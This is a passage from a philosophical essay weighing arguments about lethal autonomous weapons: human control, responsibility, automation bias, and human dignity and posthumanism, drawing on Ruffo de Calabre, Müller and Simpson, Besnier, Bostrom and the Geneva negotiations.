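Müller and Simpson, both philosophers, think that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the suffering of war. They compare a state that doesn't develop them to one that sends its infantry out without helmets. They would permit a weapon only if it exposed civilians to less risk than human soldiers would when pursuing the same target. In their proposal, an international agency would set technical standards, national bodies would license the weapons, and the law of war crimes would cover manufacturers who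 supplied a system that did not meet those standards.

They argue that some weapons could soon meet this standard, such as one that hunts tanks, which have a distinctive heat signature and no civilian use. The SKYNET arithmetic supports them. If the program in the hypothetical example examined 200 vehicles, of which 100 were tanks, it would flag on average 99 tanks and 0.1 other vehicles. False alarms far outnumber correct flags when targets are rare, as terrorists in a city are, but not when half the vehicles in a desert are tanks.

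Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a French scholar who attended the early Geneva talks as part of France's delegation, has argued along similar lines since "Terminator Ethics" (2014). He objects that opponents often judge a weapon by who makes the decision rather than by the consequences. He finds an autonomous attack on a warship in mid-ocean that harms no civilians much less objectionable than the bombing of Aleppo by humans. He proposes a code of conduct that would confine these weapons to targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians, and to situations in which a human can't make the decision. The weapons would also have to be programmed not to fire in cases of doubt.

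These conditions address much of Ruffo de Calabre's concern about discrimination, but less of her concern about the spread of weapons. A navy may use its software only at sea, but a group that steals a copy will not have signed the code and can use the software in a town. A ban has the same weakness once the software exists, so her argument is strongest against developing it.

Müller and Simpson also help her case by accepting that a remotely controlled weapon protects soldiers just as well as an autonomous one, with a human still making the decisions. They would therefore allow autonomy only for an overriding military reason, such as a need for speed, a swarm too large for people to control, or unreliable communications. But Ruffo de Calabre worries most about speed and numbers. A weapon that has to act faster than a person can think leaves no time for someone like Petrov to intervene, and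 a swarm too large to control is the autonomous weapon most like a weapon of mass destruction. Her case is strong against fast weapons and swarms aimed at people, but weak against a slow underwater weapon that can recognise only warships, where the remaining objection is mostly about responsibility.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French computer scientist, doubts that autonomous weapons are a technological revolution. A 2015 open letter had called them the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and he, Catherine Tessier and Thomas Powers criticised its reasoning in "On the Autonomy and Threat of 'Killer Robots'" (2018). Ruffo de Calabre can accept this doubt with little change to her argument. She describes AI as bringing back old dangers together, including arms races, proliferation and total war, and gradual improvements in existing weapons could also do that.

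### France's distinction and the talks in Geneva

France's position is close to hers. EGE describes an April 2021 opinion in which the French defence ministry's ethics committee distinguished SALA from SALIA, which are lethal weapon systems that integrate autonomy but remain under human control. France rejects SALA and allows SALIA under conditions.

EGE at one point defines a SALA as a weapon without *sufficient* human intervention, but elsewhere says that France finds SALA unacceptable because they escape *all* human control. Suppose an officer sends a drone to a particular valley for an hour with orders to attack any armed man it finds. The drone has not escaped all human control, so by the second description it might count as a SALIA. Ruffo de Calabre would still find it unacceptable, because no person certified the men it attacked. EGE recommends judging the quality of control over the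 whole process rather than requiring a person to approve each shot. It also warns that states may build ever more autonomous weapons and classify them as "under human control" to avoid restrictions.

Governments have the same disagreement. Naessens (2025), a member of Belgium's negotiating team, reports in *Les armes autonomes et les défis de leur régulation* that Belgium, France and Germany insist on meaningful human control, while the United States and Russia want a more flexible approach. States have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and some experts would prefer to regulate the effects of these weapons and leave the definition aside.

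States negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to begin developing international rules, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open. The talks among 128 countries will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

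The delay is awkward for supporters of regulation as well as supporters of a ban. Müller and Simpson thought in 2015 that there was enough time before 2020 to set up the essential structures. Ruffo de Calabre's red line doesn't depend on the talks in Geneva, because she addresses it to democracies deciding what they will build and use. A government could adopt it now, but it would have to decide what an officer must know about a target before the officer's approval counts as human intervention.

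## What is lost when a machine replaces a person: conscience, dignity and the posthuman

At the end of *Avons-nous le choix d’utiliser l’IA en temps de guerre*, Ruffo de Calabre writes that soldiers face the ethical question in the first person, each alone "dans la solitude de sa conscience" (in the solitude of conscience). She thinks this is essential even when an officer knows enough about a target to approve an attack. Soldiers can't settle the question by looking up what the law permits, because it also concerns whether they are respecting their own humanity, their democratic convictions and the meaning of their commitment. She adds that soldiers, because they are not machines, will sooner or later have to answer for the use of force.

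She concludes that we must always keep a choice open. She doesn't set out the argument in steps, but it seems to run as follows. Somebody ought to answer for each decision to kill. Only a being that could have decided otherwise can answer for it, and nobody can answer on another's behalf. She argued in 2012 that a machine could not have decided otherwise. So if a machine makes the decision, someone dies without anyone having faced the question that a soldier faces. On her view the people in the chain of command are still responsible for building, buying or switching on the weapon, but none of them looked at the particular person who died and decided to kill them.

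Ruffo de Calabre thinks that computer scientists have begun to notice that when an army takes soldiers off the battlefield, the ethical decision moves back towards the laboratory. Apart from the authority of the state, the designer's conscience may then be the last thing that can stop the weapon. But the designer can only refuse to build it, and can't choose to spare a particular person, because she doesn't know who the weapon will be used against.

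George Orwell gives an example of such a choice in "Looking Back on the Spanish War" (1943). An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man was a lawful target, so a machine that followed the laws of war perfectly could have killed him. This supports Ruffo de Calabre's claim that ethics goes beyond what is permitted or forbidden. Such mercy can also lead to harm, since the man may have gone on to kill someone else.

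### The cruel soldier

Other soldiers use the same freedom badly. A soldier whose friend has just died might shoot an enemy who has raised his hands, while an autonomous weapon in the same place might recognise the surrender and not fire.

Ruffo de Calabre would condemn the soldier. She traces "violence" to a Latin verb that she takes to mean exceeding limits, and says that soldiers are there to master their force, not to be cruel. She argues that an army fighting as terrorists do has no higher standard than theirs. But the dead man would surely have preferred the machine, and it helps him very little that somebody can answer for his death.

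She could have given a better reply. The machine saves the victim by not firing, and her red line only rules out machines that select a target and fire by themselves. An army could put the same recognition software in the soldier's rifle to block a shot at someone who is surrendering, and no one would be killed without a human decision.

Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 10 out of every 1,000 people who surrender to them, and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill 2. Replacing the soldiers would save eight lives. If a weapon fires only when the soldier decides to shoot and the software does not block the shot, and their errors are unrelated, the expected number of wrongful deaths falls to 0.02 per 1,000. Real errors would overlap, because smoke can hide raised hands from both a soldier and a camera. But even with complete overlap, the number would be 2, no worse than with the machine alone.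 However, the software would sometimes block a lawful shot that the soldier needed to survive.

Her position is harder to defend when an army can't combine the two, for instance when a weapon can't communicate with a human operator. She would then have to say how many extra victims she would accept to have a human make the decision, and she doesn't. It is hard to believe the number could be very large.

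### Imagination and surprise

Ruffo de Calabre also has a practical reason for keeping people involved. She fears that armies, after removing soldiers from the battlefield, will remove intelligence analysts and generals from strategic thinking. She thinks human perception, imagination, creativity and the ability to surprise would be especially valuable against machines that learn from our predictable movements.

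Her 2012 example of such creativity is the judgement of Solomon. Two women claimed the same baby. Solomon proposed cutting it in half, then gave it to the woman who withdrew her claim to save its life. Ruffo doubts that a robot could ever have such wisdom. A current AI model could easily suggest a test of that kind, though this proves little, since its training data will have included the story.

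Her own 2020 examples make it harder to treat surprise as a human speciality. She mentions Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that bluff at poker, and says Pluribus wins even at tables of six. She also reports that the American army bought Libratus for ten million dollars to help with strategic decisions.

Some evidence from Go supports her view. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15 by slowly encircling its stones, a threat it failed to recognise. But researchers had found the trick by training another program to look for weaknesses. People may be worth keeping in the command post because they fail in different ways from machines, which is a more modest claim than that only people are creative. Armies would have to keep checking this claim as the machines improve.

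### Feeling inferior to a machine

People in the command post achieve little if they simply agree with the computer. Ruffo de Calabre suggests that they may trust it too much because its calculating power gives them an inferiority complex. She compares AI in the fog of war to a blind person's white cane, which gives neither sight nor a direction to follow.

The German philosopher Günther Anders described a similar feeling, "Promethean shame," in the 1950s. Besnier (2023), in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, explains it as the discouragement of people who no longer feel equal to the quality and power of the things they make. Anders thought this shame made people want to resemble their products, while Ruffo de Calabre has the simpler worry that people may stop checking those products.

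People do often stop checking a machine's work, but shame may not be the reason. In "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Students with a usually reliable aid that failed to flag those events responded correctly to 59%. They may have watched less closely because they had the aid. People can also trust machines too little. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it forecast better than they did.

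Teaching officers how the software works, as Ruffo de Calabre recommends, should help those who are in awe of it, but it would do less for those who have no time to question it. In *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA* (2026), a March interview with Claire Legros for *Le Monde*, she said that the growing number of AI-targeted strikes in Iran and Gaza already had serious consequences for the protection of civilians. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender, which would leave even a confident officer little time for doubt. The Israeli army disputed Abraham's account and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

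### Human dignity

In her freely available writings, Ruffo de Calabre does not seem to take a position on transhumanism, posthumanism or Christian anthropology, the Christian account of what a human being is. She does write about replacement, but mostly about robots taking over human jobs rather than a new species succeeding humans. The back cover of *Itinéraire d'un robot tueur* (Ruffo de Calabre, 2018) describes a human and a robot who challenge each other, and the better fighter will replace the other in war. It presents killer robots as a case of robots replacing humanity "dans ses tâches, ses décisions et ses devoirs" (in its tasks, decisions and duties). She raises the end of humanity in her 2020 article, and KIKK advertised a 2019 talk in which she was to ask whether AI was the Terminator's real name, but in both cases extermination is a danger rather than an ideal.

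She also tends to write about humanity more than dignity. She comes closest to an argument from dignity when she compares autonomous weapons to algorithms that decide bank loans. It is hard enough, she says, when an algorithm refuses someone credit because one variable has lowered their score, but it would be far worse if a machine scored people statistically and crossing a threshold amounted to a death sentence. She says that people targeted by drones can't defend themselves against the accusation of being terrorists, and that autonomous weapons would share this problem.

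Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued explicitly that an autonomous weapon treats its victims as targets to process and leaves them no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. One could object that the victims of an artillery shell have no such chance either. Heyns could answer that a person at least decided to fire the shell. The objection to killing people on the basis of a score is a good one, but it also applies when a human pulls the trigger, as with SKYNET.

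In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published "Antiqua et nova", a note on artificial and human intelligence. They describe human intelligence as belonging to a whole person who has a body, lives in relationships and seeks truth, whereas AI performs tasks. They hold that people have dignity because God created them in his image. In their view, this dignity doesn't depend on skill or success, so an unconscious person has as much of it as anyone else. They also repeat Pope Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

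Other Catholic statements make a similar argument. Francis told the G7 that our tools will reveal the unique dignity of human beings only if we make sure they serve people (Vatican, 2024). Abi Ghanem and Saldi (2021), of the Holy See's mission to the UN in Geneva, complain that fascination with technology has often outpaced responsibility and conscience. *La révolution de l'IA* (2026), from the Catholic forum Semaines sociales de France, repeats a papal test for any innovation, which includes whether it respects each individual's inalienable dignity.

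The Catholic account has an advantage over any argument based on imagination and creativity, because no improvement in machines could weaken it. It also protects people who have little of either. But it depends on a premise about God that many of the people who buy and regulate weapons don't share.

### Besnier on the wish to escape our limits

Jean-Michel Besnier, who co-supervised her thesis, defends human limits without appealing to God. He uses "posthumanism" to mean either the idea that something will or should succeed humanity as we know it, or a system of values to replace traditional humanism. He first met the second idea in a 1999 lecture by the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. Transhumanism, the movement to use technology to enhance human capacities beyond their present limits, leads to posthumanism in the first sense if people take it far enough.

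Besnier thinks that both movements try to escape vulnerability. Their supporters hope to manufacture babies to order, abolish suffering, cure every disease, stop ageing and defeat death, if necessary by copying the contents of the brain onto a chip. He says that doing all this would abolish the human being. He retells a story from Anders about a dying man who asked whether someone could preserve him like tinned fruit. Anders thought that people had come to resent being unique because a person, unlike a mass-produced object, can't be replaced. Besnier concludes that anyone who rejects posthumanism must accept a "conception finitiste de l'humain", a view of human beings as essentially limited.

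This is persuasive about the tinned fruit but less so about medicine. Besnier's list includes tiny robots that destroy tumours, and a person whose tumour has gone is still mortal and no less human. He answers that transhumanists want a break with humanity rather than progress within it. Some of them do, but Transumanisti.it's *The Italian Transhumanist Manifesto* lists citizens' health and slower ageing among its fundamental values, and casts the human race as the protagonist of the coming changes. Besnier would need to say where the break comes between curing cancer and copying brains.

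### Could a posthuman have dignity?

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, argues in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that posthumans could have dignity. He says the word can mean either a moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, or a kind of excellence or nobility that people have in different degrees. He sees no reason why a being with a much longer life or a much better mind should lack that moral status, and thinks it might have more of the excellence. He adds that our own way of life might look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet we don't think we have lost our dignity.

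This answers the claim that only unmodified humans can have dignity, but it doesn't show that posthumans would respect the dignity of everyone else. Laurent Alexandre, a French writer who has often debated Besnier, warns that people who fail to keep up with AI will be the "chimpanzees of the future", and humans have not treated chimpanzees well. Bostrom thinks that human and posthuman dignity can exist together, but whether they would in practice depends on politics.

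Ruffo de Calabre's argument seems compatible with Bostrom's. She asks whether somebody can decide, refuse and answer for the decision, and a soldier with enhanced eyesight can still do all of that. A drug that removed all of a soldier's scruples would undermine that ability. The French defence ministry's ethics committee made a similar distinction in a 2020 opinion on enhanced soldiers, rejecting enhancements that would impair a soldier's free will in the use of force.

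A copied mind would be a harder case for her. It would be a program, and in 2012 she denied that a program could be free. But if the copy remembered the person's promises and felt ashamed of the person's crimes, it would be odd to deny that it had a conscience merely because it ran on a chip.

### Does she need God?

Her argument for keeping a human choice doesn't require a religious premise. It rests on the claims that people can answer for what they do, that somebody should answer for a killing, and that the machines in question can't answer for what they do, all of which an atheist can accept. She uses Solomon only as an illustration, and she brings the soul and God into the 2012 paper as part of her reading of Kant. Her authority for conscience in war is the Martens clause, a provision in the Hague conventions of 1899 and 1907 that appeals to the demands of the *public* conscience.

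If she argued from religion that conscience requires a soul only God can give, she could make the stronger claim that no machine, however well engineered, could ever have a conscience. Without that premise, she has to leave open the possibility that a future machine could answer for its actions.

Her phrase about solitude closely resembles one in *Gaudium et spes* (1965), where the bishops of the Second Vatican Council called conscience the place where a person is alone with God. Ruffo de Calabre describes the soldier only as alone, and she says that the soldier will have to answer sooner or later, but not to whom. Many war criminals never see a court and some feel no remorse, so as a prediction this would be safe only if there were a last judgement. But her argument requires only that a court, a victim's family or the soldier's own conscience could fairly demand an answer, even if none of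 them ever does.
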